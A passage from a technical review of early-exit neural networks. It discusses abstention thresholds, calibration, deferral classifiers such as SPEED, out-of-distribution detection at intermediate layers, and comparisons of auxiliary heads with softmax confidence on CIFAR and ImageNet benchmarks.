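A high stop score alone isn't enough reason to abstain, because the score is high both for pictures the head gets right and for hopeless ones. The system returns a label in both cases. A high stop score combined with low confidence might indicate a hopeless picture, but Kubaty and colleagues did not test this.

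Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk (2023), in *Adaptive Early Exiting for Collaborative Inference over Noisy Wireless Channels*, used a similar target for a device that either answers from one head or sends its features to a server. An ideal rule that knows the true labels would send features only when the head is wrong and the final output is right. It would keep more than 85% of CIFAR-100 images on the device, while the practical rules kept about 45% at a medium noise level.

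In that system, the head's average confidence was twice as high on right answers as on wrong ones for some classes, but about the same on both for others. Setting a separate threshold for each class worked no better than using a single threshold. Jankowski and colleagues attribute this partly to the head's mistakes, because the system picks the threshold for the class the head predicts, which may be the wrong class.

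### Does calibration help abstention?

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a classifier better at choosing when to abstain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that correcting confidences without changing their order doesn't change which images are accepted at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order a little. In their CIFAR-100 tests, it greatly improved calibration but barely improved the choice of when to abstain. Averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

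Some calibration methods make a network's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods that act during training. One of them, label smoothing, trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty in the true class. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a 110-layer ResNet's AUROC for this separation from 0.91 to 0.82. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that calibration with proper techniques can help detect errors in certain tasks.

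Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold based on the penalties for errors and abstentions, because the rule "abstain when 1 − p exceeds a" only makes sense if p is close to a true probability. However, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work which found that thresholding a classifier's confidence is generally suboptimal. The alternative is to learn the decision to abstain separately.

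### A separate classifier for abstention

Bajpai and Hanawal's method, SPEED, takes this approach. It adds a linear layer, called a *deferral classifier*, beside each head. After training the heads, Bajpai and Hanawal freeze the network and train each deferral classifier to output a hardness score between 0 and 1. They count as hard the third of the training inputs on which the heads give the true class the lowest average probability. They considered using the variation between heads instead, but an input on which every head is confidently wrong shows little variation. In BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 110 million weights, the deferral classifiers have 9,216 weights in total.

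At each layer before the last, the system abstains if the hardness score reaches a threshold β. Otherwise it answers if the head's confidence reaches a threshold α, and continues if not. At the last layer it checks only confidence, and abstains below α. Here are four invented pictures, with α = 0.90 and β = 0.65:

| Picture | Head 1: hardness, confidence | Head 2: hardness, confidence | Final confidence | Result |
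|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a standard pose | 0.20, 0.94 | not computed | not computed | answers at head 1 |
| Horse from a rare viewpoint | 0.50, 0.41 | 0.45, 0.72 | 0.93 | answers at the end |
| Bird that resembles an airplane | 0.58, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.96 | not computed | abstains at head 2 |
| Blurred horse | 0.55, 0.38 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.52 | abstains at the end |

Checking hardness as well as confidence can keep the system from answering or abstaining too early. Head 2 is confident enough to answer for the bird, but the system checks hardness first. The horse from the rare viewpoint still reaches the final output despite low confidence at two heads.

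Both thresholds affect abstention. On film reviews, with α at 0.85, raising β from 0.55 to 0.75 increased coverage from 93.2% to 96.3% and selective risk from 3.2% to 4.1%. With β at 0.65, raising α from 0.75 to 0.95 reduced coverage from 96.5% to 89.9% and selective risk from 4.1% to 1.9%. A higher α delays answers, so more inputs go through more hardness checks or fail the confidence test at the end.

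The hardness labels don't quite match the decision the system has to make. Suppose six heads assign the true class probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. The average is 0.375, which could put the input in the hardest third even though the last two heads are right. A deferral classifier trained on such inputs may abstain on some inputs that only needed more layers. Kubaty and colleagues' third case, where the current and all later heads are wrong, would be a more exact target.

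### How accurate must the deferral classifier be?

Bajpai and Hanawal derive a limit on the deferral classifier's error rate. Let q be the head's error rate and d the deferral classifier's. They assume that d is the same on right and wrong answers, so the deferral classifier lets through a share d of the wrong answers and withholds a share d of the right ones. Out of all inputs, qd then receive a wrong label and (1 − q)(1 − d) a right one. To keep the selective risk below a target γ, the system needs

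qd / [qd + (1 − q)(1 − d)] < γ

Taking the reciprocal of both sides and subtracting 1 gives

(1 − q)(1 − d) / (qd) > 1/γ − 1

and solving for d gives

d < 1 / [1 + (1/γ − 1) · q/(1 − q)]

With a head error of 0.2 and a target risk of 0.1, the limit is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.25) = 1/3.25, or about 0.31. At that limit, for every 1,000 inputs, the head accepts about 62 of its 200 wrong answers and 554 of its 800 right ones, so about 10% of the accepted answers (62/616) are wrong.

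Bajpai and Hanawal consider this condition easy to meet, but when d is at its limit, the system abstains on 38% of inputs, and most of those abstentions withhold a correct answer. The limit also falls quickly for weaker heads or stricter targets. With the same head, a 5% target requires d below 0.17. For a head that is wrong on 76% of pictures, like the first one in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a 10% target requires d below 0.034.

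The 31% limit depends on the assumption of equal error rates. If the head is wrong on 20% of inputs, a deferral classifier that calls every input easy misjudges only those 20%, which is under the limit. But it never abstains, so the selective risk stays at 20%, twice the target. Real deferral classifiers are unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often, so one would have to measure the two rates separately. Even then, the formula would describe only the system's average behaviour, and guaranteeing a limit on errors requires statistical methods for setting the thresholds.

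### Results on text and pictures

The main results are for text, not images. Across eight datasets of reviews, questions and sentence pairs, BERT was wrong on 10.6% of inputs when it answered them all. With SPEED, it answered 86.0% of inputs, got 4.9% of those wrong, and ran 2.05 times as fast as the full network. The speed-up counts only BERT's layers, so an average input passed through about six of the twelve. It excludes the work of the expert who receives the other 14% of inputs and, in these experiments, always labels them correctly.

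A threshold on BERT's final softmax output gave 5.9% risk at 83.9% coverage, according to the results for the individual datasets, though the average risk printed in the paper is 6.3%. When Bajpai and Hanawal trained SPEED on one dataset and tested it on another, selective risk rose to 13.2% and coverage fell to 79.1%.

The appendix extends the CIFAR-10 test with a MobileNet, mentioned earlier, to Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of objects, and to blurred versions of both sets:

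| Pictures | Error without abstention | SPEED: selective risk | SPEED: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.5% | 4.1% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest blur | 21.7% | 13.8% | 85.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 21.7% | 14.8% | 89.3% |
| Caltech-256, strongest blur | 28.4% | 18.5% | 81.8% |

On clear CIFAR-10 pictures, the share of all pictures with a wrong label fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, while the system abstained on only 4.7%. If the heads otherwise gave the same labels as the full network, about three-quarters of the abstentions prevented a wrong label. SelectiveNet had a slightly lower selective risk (the error rate among labelled pictures) of 3.9%, but it labelled only 92.2% of the pictures. The method works considerably less well on blurred pictures. On the most blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, about one label in seven is wrong even after the system abstains on 15% of them.

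Bajpai and Hanawal don't report a speed-up for the images, so it isn't clear how many of these abstentions happened early. They also don't compare SPEED with a system that, like Zellinger and colleagues', abstains early based only on very low confidence. It's therefore hard to tell how much of SPEED's advantage comes from the hardness score and how much from being allowed to abstain before the last layer.

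## Do early exits help detect out-of-distribution inputs?

Early exits can help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images, mainly through methods that measure how closely an image resembles the training data at an intermediate layer. Some of these methods can reject an image before the rest of the network runs. They are good at catching OOD images that differ from the training data in simple ways, such as colour, but new classes that resemble the known ones are much harder to detect at any depth. The labels from the exit heads are less useful because each head has to choose a known class even if the image belongs to none of them, and heads that share most of their features often choose the same one.

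### Heads that agree on the wrong class

Aketi and colleagues tested their two-head system on images from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table shows the percentage of these images that received "no decision", along with the detection rate for ordinary errors and the false-abstention rate.

| Known classes | Backbone | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN | Ordinary errors | False abstentions |
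|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 44 | 48 | 64 | 44 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 61 | 68 | 70 | 44 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 43 | 38 | 38 | 46 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 51 | 11 |

The ResNets detected more out-of-distribution images than ordinary errors. The CIFAR-100 VGG-16 detected fewer out-of-distribution images than ordinary errors, and it labeled 62% of the house-number images instead of abstaining, even though CIFAR-100 has no class for numbers.

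The two heads agreed on at least 62% of the house numbers, since the system returns a label only when they agree. Heads that guessed independently and evenly among 100 classes would agree 1% of the time. Independent heads could reach 62% agreement only if both assigned at least 62% of the house numbers to the same class. Whether or not the heads are independent, they share most of their mistakes.

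Many of these labels were also confident. The ResNet-34 system stopped at the heads for 85% of OOD pictures and abstained on about 59%. If both figures are averages over the same three datasets, the heads must have confidently agreed on a label for at least a quarter of the OOD pictures.

### Measuring familiarity instead of agreement

Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, used the heads of an MSDNet as OOD detectors. Instead of comparing the heads' labels, they computed an energy score from a single head's class scores z(c), before the softmax:

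−E(x) = log Σ_c exp(z(c))

The negative energy, −E, is high if at least one class has a high score, and low if none does. The softmax loses that information because it depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head gives three classes the scores 8, 2 and 2 for one picture, and 4, −2 and −2 for another. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.995 for both, but −E is about 8 for the first and 4 for the second, so −E shows that the second picture is less familiar and MSP doesn't.

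Raw energy scores from different heads are not comparable. If exp(−E) is proportional to the probability of seeing a picture x, then at head k

log pₖ(x) = −Eₖ(x) − log Zₖ

where Zₖ adds up exp(−Eₖ) over all possible pictures. Nobody can compute Zₖ, but with one classifier it is a constant and doesn't affect the ranking. With several heads, each has its own constant. Lin and colleagues remove it by subtracting the head's average score on in-distribution pictures:

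Aₖ(x) = −Eₖ(x) − mean(−Eₖ)

Suppose the average score is 6 at the first head and 14 at the last, and the system subtracts each head's average from its scores. A picture that scores 9 at the first head gets +3, so it is more familiar than usual. One that scores 11 at the last head gets −3, so it is less familiar than usual, although its raw score is higher. The system can then use one threshold for all heads. But the adjustment corrects only the average, so if one head's scores are more spread out than another's, the same threshold will still reject different shares of ordinary pictures. The adjustment raised AUROC by less than 0.01 over raw energy.

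MOOD chooses the head before running the network, from the number of bits L(x) that the picture takes up after lossless compression:

head = min(⌈k · L(x) / L_max⌉, k)

Here k is the number of outputs, L_max is the largest compressed size among in-distribution pictures, and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. With five outputs and an L_max of 20,000 bits, a handwritten digit that compresses to 3,000 bits gives 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, so the system uses the first output. A street scene of 13,000 bits gives 3.25, so it uses the fourth. The idea is that an early output is enough to detect that a grey digit doesn't belong among colour photographs of animals. Lin and colleagues don't choose the output by confidence because the network saw no OOD pictures in training.

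An image's compressed size determines only which head is used, and the adjusted energy at that head determines whether the classifier abstains. If it doesn't abstain, the same head supplies the label. A known animal against a plain background may therefore get its label from a weak early head, but this reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

### What MOOD gains from its heads

Lin and colleagues tested MOOD on ten OOD datasets, from handwritten digits to detailed scenes. They report that it used 22% fewer FLOPs than the full network on average and 71% fewer on the simplest dataset, though the FLOPs they list imply an average reduction of about 24%. The average AUROC was 0.913 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and about 0.85 with CIFAR-100. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, MOOD detected 72% of OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100.

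On CIFAR-100, always using the same head works about as well as choosing one for each picture:

| Head used | FLOPs (millions) | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 27 | 0.777 | 0.708 | 65.4% |
| Always 2 | 52 | 0.831 | 0.572 | 71.2% |
| Always 3 | 69 | 0.847 | 0.578 | 74.3% |
| Always 4 | 88 | 0.853 | 0.571 | 75.1% |
| Always final output | 105 | 0.845 | 0.592 | 75.4% |
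| By compressed size | 79 | 0.851 | 0.571 | 75.3% |
| At random | 69 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 73.0% |

The fourth head has a slightly higher average AUROC than MOOD (0.8531 against 0.8507) but needs 11% more computation. The third head needs 13% less computation than MOOD, and its average AUROC is less than 0.004 lower. These AUROC differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Early heads were best for simple datasets, such as small pictures of clothing, and later heads were best for detailed scenes. But a system that expects a broad mix of OOD images could use the third or fourth head for every image and lose very little.

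Much of MOOD's advantage over MSP comes from using the energy score rather than from choosing among heads. At the final output of the same CIFAR-100 network, AUROC was 0.783 with MSP and 0.845 with energy, so choosing among heads added only about 0.005. On CIFAR-10, switching to energy and choosing among heads each added about 0.008. The heads more clearly help by saving computation.

Lin and colleagues also tried checking the heads in order and rejecting an image as soon as one head flagged it as out-of-distribution. This needed less computation, but FPR95 rose from 0.571 to 0.664, which is worse than picking heads at random. This may be partly because an in-distribution image then has to pass five checks instead of one, so each check must be more lenient.

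### One early layer

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, had already shown that a single early layer can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They reduced each feature map in one layer of a trained network to its average absolute value, then trained a one-class support vector machine on the results. This classifier learns a boundary around the training images without needing examples of anything else. A new image outside the boundary is suspect.

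Choosing which layer to use for detection requires OOD images. Abdelzad and colleagues trained a detector on every layer, measured how well each one separated images of known classes from an OOD dataset, and kept the best. For a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer worked best with each of four OOD datasets, so the choice may not depend much on which OOD images are available. But the same design trained on CIFAR-100 worked best at the ninth residual layer, so the choice does depend on the known classes.

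At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the ResNet's MSP accepted 36% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, and the early layer accepted 8%. With VGG-16, MSP accepted 36% and the early layer 26%. These results are somewhat optimistic because Tiny ImageNet was also used to choose the layer. On house numbers, which were not used to choose it, the early layer still did much better, accepting 4% with the ResNet against 21% for MSP.

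It is less clear what the early layers responded to. The OOD images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which can leave traces in edges and fine texture. A detector that responded to those traces would score well on this test without distinguishing new classes from known ones.

### Rejecting a picture at a branch

Dymond, Stein and Gunn (2023), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, built a system that can abstain partway through the network. They used a ResNet-18 with three heads, which they call branches, and a final output. At each branch, the system follows three steps:

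1. If the entropy of the branch's output is low enough, it answers.
2. Otherwise, it compares the picture's features at that branch with those of the training pictures. If the distance to the 50th nearest one is too large, it rejects the picture.
3. If neither condition holds, it continues to the next branch.

The distance in step 2 is meant to separate hard pictures of known classes from pictures of something else. A blurred picture of a horse may have high entropy but still lie close to the training pictures, so the system keeps computing. If no earlier step has stopped the picture, the system always answers at the final output.

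The table gives the AUROC of the distance at each branch, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes:

| OOD pictures | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Textures | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SVHN | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The first branch detects all four out-of-distribution datasets poorly. House numbers are easiest to detect at the second branch, and the other three datasets at the final output, where stopping no longer saves computation.

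The order of the steps is a weakness because an OOD image that gets a confident label exits in step 1, before the system measures any distance. Dymond and colleagues found that texture images often got confident outputs even at the first branch. Bajpai and Hanawal's system avoids this problem by checking hardness before confidence.

How many OOD pictures the system rejects depends on how much accuracy on the known classes the user will give up. These are the best detection rates for three levels of accuracy, relative to the original network:

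| Accuracy kept | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Textures | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 22% | 33% | 27% |
| 95% | 42% | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| 90% | 62% | 76% | 82% | 90% |

Without losing accuracy, the system detected less than 3% of any OOD dataset. Rejecting many more OOD inputs early therefore means losing accuracy, which is a bigger problem if OOD images are rare and most of the loss falls on ordinary ones.

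Dymond and colleagues measured computation on a mixture in which half the pictures were OOD. At a strict rejection threshold, the largest reduction in computation compared with ordinary early exits ranged from 5% for CIFAR-100 to 10% for SVHN. The nearest-neighbour search could cancel part of this reduction. If each picture has 512 features, comparing one picture with all 50,000 training pictures takes about 26 million multiplications, or about 5% of what the full network uses. The system may have to repeat the search at several branches.

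### Why the best depth differs for errors and OOD inputs

On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, Aketi and colleagues placed their heads at layers 7 and 8 to detect misclassified images. Abdelzad and colleagues used the second convolutional layer of a VGG-16 to detect out-of-distribution images. The two methods differ, but there is also a good reason for the difference in depth.

A misclassified picture, such as the bird that resembles an airplane, may have ordinary colours, edges and lighting. The difficulty is telling two known classes apart, and a layer can show a conflict between them only if it is deep enough to represent them.

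Early layers may show that an image is OOD long before the network can classify it. For example, a black-and-white digit has the wrong colours for a set of animal photographs, and an early layer can detect that without being able to recognise any animals. Later layers may even discard this evidence, because they are trained to separate the known classes and don't need to preserve colours or textures that don't help with that.

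*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) supports this explanation. Its detector used both an early and a late stage of a network, and removing the early stage lowered AUROC from 0.916 to 0.899 on house numbers. The late stage was more important for new classes from CIFAR-100. Corrupted pictures also tend to stand out at hidden layers. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) found that the best hidden layer separated foggy CIFAR-10 pictures from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the final scores.

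New classes that look like known ones are more like misclassified pictures in this respect. If a classifier trained only on dogs is shown a wolf, the fur and grass in the picture look ordinary. Only features that distinguish kinds of animal could reveal that the wolf is new, and the network may never have learned the ones that separate wolves from dogs. This may be why Dymond and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 kept improving up to the final output.

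The pattern has exceptions. In the same experiment, texture pictures were also easiest to detect at the end of the network, although one might expect an early layer to catch them. Depth is at best a rough guide, and its reliability depends on how varied the training pictures are.

### ImageNet and classes close to the known ones

ImageNet pictures vary so much that unusual colours or textures are hard to define. *Catalyst* (2026) compared activation statistics from the four stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The statistics for known and OOD pictures overlapped heavily in the first three stages, and only the last stage separated them well. The paper attributes this to early features, such as edges and colour blobs, being common to all natural photographs.

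Guglielmo and Masana were more optimistic. They calculated an energy score from the activations of every layer and compared the best hidden layer with the final class scores. The "near" OOD pictures show classes close to ImageNet's, and the "far" ones are less similar. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Backbone | Near: final scores | Near: best hidden layer | Far: final scores | Far: best hidden layer |
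|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.759 | 0.790 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.652 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.629 | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.884 |

The gains are large for EfficientNet, a newer convolutional network, and for the vision transformer, but small for ResNet-50. These gains are upper limits, because Guglielmo and Masana used the OOD pictures themselves to find the best layer and to decide whether high or low energy should indicate an OOD picture. The second choice was needed because some layers gave OOD pictures lower energy than known ones. A deployed system would have to make both choices in advance. On CIFAR-10, their best method for combining the energies of all layers without this knowledge had an AUROC of 0.85 on near and 0.89 on far OOD pictures, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for the final scores alone.

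Later work confirms that the choice of layer is the main obstacle. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) found that the most useful layers of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, change with the type of OOD picture. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that in medical images the most useful layers depend on the kind of scan. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) reports the same difficulty outside image classification, in models built to detect outliers. Stopping at the best layer for each dataset improved average performance by 4.7% to 7.3%, but stopping at the same layer for every dataset brought no comparable gain.

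Combining several layers avoids having to find the single best one. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each class at several convolutional layers. It then measures how closely a new picture matches its most similar class at each layer, and averages the results. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it beat all nine methods in the comparison, including MSP and energy. With RegNet, another convolutional network, it came second, with an AUROC 3.5 points below that of a method that limits unusually large activations near the end of the network. The tests used OOD pictures of scenes, textures, plants and animals, but did not include the benchmarks designed for near classes.

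Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, did test near classes, mostly with CLIP. They found that a single intermediate layer rarely beats the final one on ImageNet, but that averaging the confidence of a few well-chosen layers often does. Their method needs only in-distribution pictures to choose the layers. On two near-OOD benchmarks, it changed the results as follows:

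| Benchmark | AUROC, final layer | AUROC, several layers | FPR95, final layer | FPR95, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 0.735 | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.667 |
| SSB-hard | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.905 | 0.828 |

The improvement is substantial, but the system would still accept two-thirds of the new classes in NINCO and more than four-fifths of those in SSB-hard. The gain may also not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Vision transformers trained only to classify gained very little from combining layers, because their early layers spread probability almost evenly over the classes.

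Combining layers also loses the computation saved by exiting early if the final layer is one of them, as it always is in Meza De la Jara and colleagues' method. Gul and colleagues describe a system that does stop early, ESOOD, which trains one-class support vector machines at several depths and chooses a layer for each image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its average AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.908 for MSP and 0.950 for *Prototype Fusion*. Gul and colleagues note that maintaining so many detectors can take a lot of resources.

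Some failures on near classes come from the benchmarks. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined OOD pictures that its detector had confidently accepted as known. In SSB-hard, these included hot air balloons accepted as ImageNet's "balloon" and cruise liners accepted as "ocean liner". Another picture, labeled as black olives, showed a pizza, which is an ImageNet class. Older tests have similar problems. Nine of the ten classes in STL10, one of the OOD datasets used to test MOOD, are also classes in CIFAR-10. Accepting such a picture raises a detector's measured FPR95, even though the classifier's label may be correct.

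## Do auxiliary heads detect errors better than the final softmax score?

Auxiliary heads usually don't detect errors better than the final softmax score. In the most direct test, on all four networks, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) caught more misclassified images than agreement between two heads. Heads seem more useful as a supplement to the final output, though they add little when the training labels are clean and MSP already works well.

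Aketi and colleagues ran that test on their CIFAR networks. For each network, they set the MSP threshold to withhold the same share of right answers as the heads. The selective risks for MSP follow from these rates:

| Dataset | Backbone | Errors caught: heads | Errors caught: MSP | Selective risk: heads | Selective risk: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 44% | 57% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
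| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44% | 66% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 46% | 51% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 51% | 63% | 15.6% | 11.9% |

In the first row, the backbone makes 788 errors on 10,000 images. MSP catches 57% of them, which leaves 339. It also withholds 6.1% of the 9,212 correct answers, which leaves 8,650. Selective risk is therefore 339/8,989, or 3.8%.

MSP has a slight advantage here because it abstains on more pictures. Its coverage is 89.9%, against 90.9% for the heads. To match that coverage, MSP would have to label about 102 more pictures. About 44% of the pictures it withheld were errors, and the share should be lower among those closest to the threshold. If so, the extra labels would add at most 45 errors and MSP's selective risk would be at most 4.2%, still lower than that of the heads.

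The 13-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, because with 788 errors the standard error of each detection rate is under 2 points. But Aketi and colleagues report only one network of each kind, and another training run might change both rates.

Agreement outperformed MSP by 1 to 9 points on adversarial images and, unlike MSP, saved computation. The adversarial result depends on the attack, however. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, point out that softmax scores easily detect images altered just enough to change the label. A stronger attack could push the wrong class's probability close to 100%, which would make MSP useless. The attack in this comparison was also not designed to fool the heads. Researchers still use inconsistencies between layers to detect adversarial attacks. For example, the detector in *A Few Large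 Shifts* (2025) reconstructs the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer and measures the reconstruction error.

### Can a vote have an AUROC?

Aketi and colleagues compared the two methods at a single false-abstention rate. They argue that AUROC "can not be computed" for a vote because AUROC needs a score with an adjustable threshold. Weiss and colleagues left some methods out of their benchmark for a similar reason.

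Strictly speaking, this is wrong. AUROC compares random pairs of an error and a right answer, so it exists even for a score with only two values if ties count one half. If a rule catches a share d of the errors and withholds a share f of the right answers, then

AUROC = d(1 − f) + ½[df + (1 − d)(1 − f)] = (1 + d − f) / 2

For the two heads on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, this gives an AUROC of 0.69. MSP's would be 0.75 if it also had only one threshold, the one in the table. Using MSP's full AUROC would be unfair to the heads, because their vote produces so many ties.

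With more heads, the vote becomes a graded score. *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) counts votes to decide when an input should exit:

V = (votes for the most popular class) / lᵏ

Here l is the number of heads that have voted, and k, which is at least 0 and below 1, controls how much the score falls as more heads vote. The input exits once V reaches a threshold. A similar count can serve for abstention. In this invented example, a network has four heads, and the system abstains if at least a certain number of them contradict the final label:

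| Heads that contradict the final label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Detection rate at this minimum | False-abstention rate at this minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 40% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 80% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 600 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The rates in the last two columns trace a curve with an AUROC of 0.80. A fixed rule that abstains when at least two heads disagree with the final prediction would have an AUROC of only 0.74. The confusion score and Dissector's validity score give finer curves because they use the heads' probabilities. Even the two-head system could produce a finer score if it used the lower of the two heads' confidences to rank the pictures on which they agree.

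Ties also affect the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one sorts the pictures from most to least trusted, takes the error rate among the first r pictures for every r, and averages these rates, so lower is better. For tied pictures, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the error rate expected if their order were random. For 620 pictures in the example, no head contradicts the final label, but 20 of these labels are wrong. The expected error rate is thus 3.2% however few of the 620 the system labels. A user who needs a lower risk can't get it from this vote, while a finer score might rank most of the 20 errors last.

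### MSP in independent benchmarks

Methods more elaborate than a vote have also not consistently beaten MSP. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods across several sources of failure and found none that beat the softmax baseline on all of them. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. tested nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. No advanced method consistently outperformed the softmax baseline, and methods that were better at detecting OOD inputs were not necessarily better at detecting errors.

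Newer work supports this result. Shin and Kim compared 19 methods on ImageNet networks, using corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and natural pictures that are hard to classify. On the three networks they describe in most detail, the best method based on features alone had an AUROC about 0.02 to 0.03 lower than MSP. None of the 19 methods used auxiliary heads.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC over AUROC because AUROC can be higher for a worse classifier. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, and a score separates them from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80. A second classifier makes the same errors and 100 more, and the score ranks all the new errors as more suspect than any correct answer. The second classifier's AUROC is about 0.90, even though it makes twice as many errors. This matters for heads trained jointly with the backbone.

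Weiss and colleagues did include a method with heads. They tested 16 detectors, including Dissector, on four network designs for handwritten digits and four for small pictures of clothing, and trained each design five times. The detectors had to separate ordinary pictures from four kinds of difficult ones:

- ambiguous pictures, such as a shape between a 3 and an 8
- adversarial pictures
- corrupted pictures
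- invalid pictures, which were digits for the clothing networks and clothing for the digit networks.

The table compares MSP and Dissector with a distance-based detector, MDSA, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of training pictures in the predicted class. The scores are AUROC:

| Known classes | Difficult pictures | MSP | Dissector | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ambiguous | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
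| Digits | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Digits | Corrupted | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Digits | Invalid | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Clothing | Ambiguous | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Clothing | Corrupted | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Clothing | Invalid | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Weiss and colleagues conclude that detectors complement each other and that a system needs several kinds. Dissector and MSP are a poor pair because they have nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. Their results differ by more than 0.03 only on adversarial pictures of clothing. Dissector measures how strongly each layer supports the final label, so it may detect much the same uncertainty as MSP. MDSA complements MSP better. It does far better than MSP on unfamiliar pictures, but ranks ambiguous pictures as less suspect than ordinary ones, perhaps because the training data included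 ambiguous pictures.

This benchmark counts corrupted digits as difficult and ordinary digits as ordinary, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. It therefore does not directly measure how well the detectors find misclassified pictures.

### Do heads add anything to the final output?

A signal weaker than MSP can still help if it catches different errors. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues tested this in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018). They trained a ResNet on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, froze it, and used another 10,000 images to train linear classifiers on its intermediate layers. These classifiers are effectively auxiliary heads. They then trained a second model to predict whether the network was right, using the outputs of all these classifiers and the network's final output.

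As a control, they trained the same kind of model on the final output alone. This matters because a trained model can use all ten class probabilities, while MSP uses only the largest. They also repeated the experiment with 30% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, which lowered the network's test accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The table gives AUROC for the better of their two kinds of model. The OOD tests mixed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

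| Test | Training labels | MSP | Model using the final output | Model using all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified pictures | Clean | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Misclassified pictures | Noisy | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| With OOD pictures | Clean | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| With OOD pictures | Noisy | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, adding the intermediate layers did not improve the AUROC at two decimal places. With noisy labels, the AUROC for detecting misclassified images was 0.14 higher than with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The intermediate layers contributed 0.08 of that gain, and better use of the final output contributed 0.06. The second model relied mainly on the final output's two highest probabilities when labels were clean, but with noisy labels it relied on the five preceding layers and made almost no use of the final output. Chen and colleagues suggest that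 label noise damages the final output most, so the earlier layers provide a more reliable signal.

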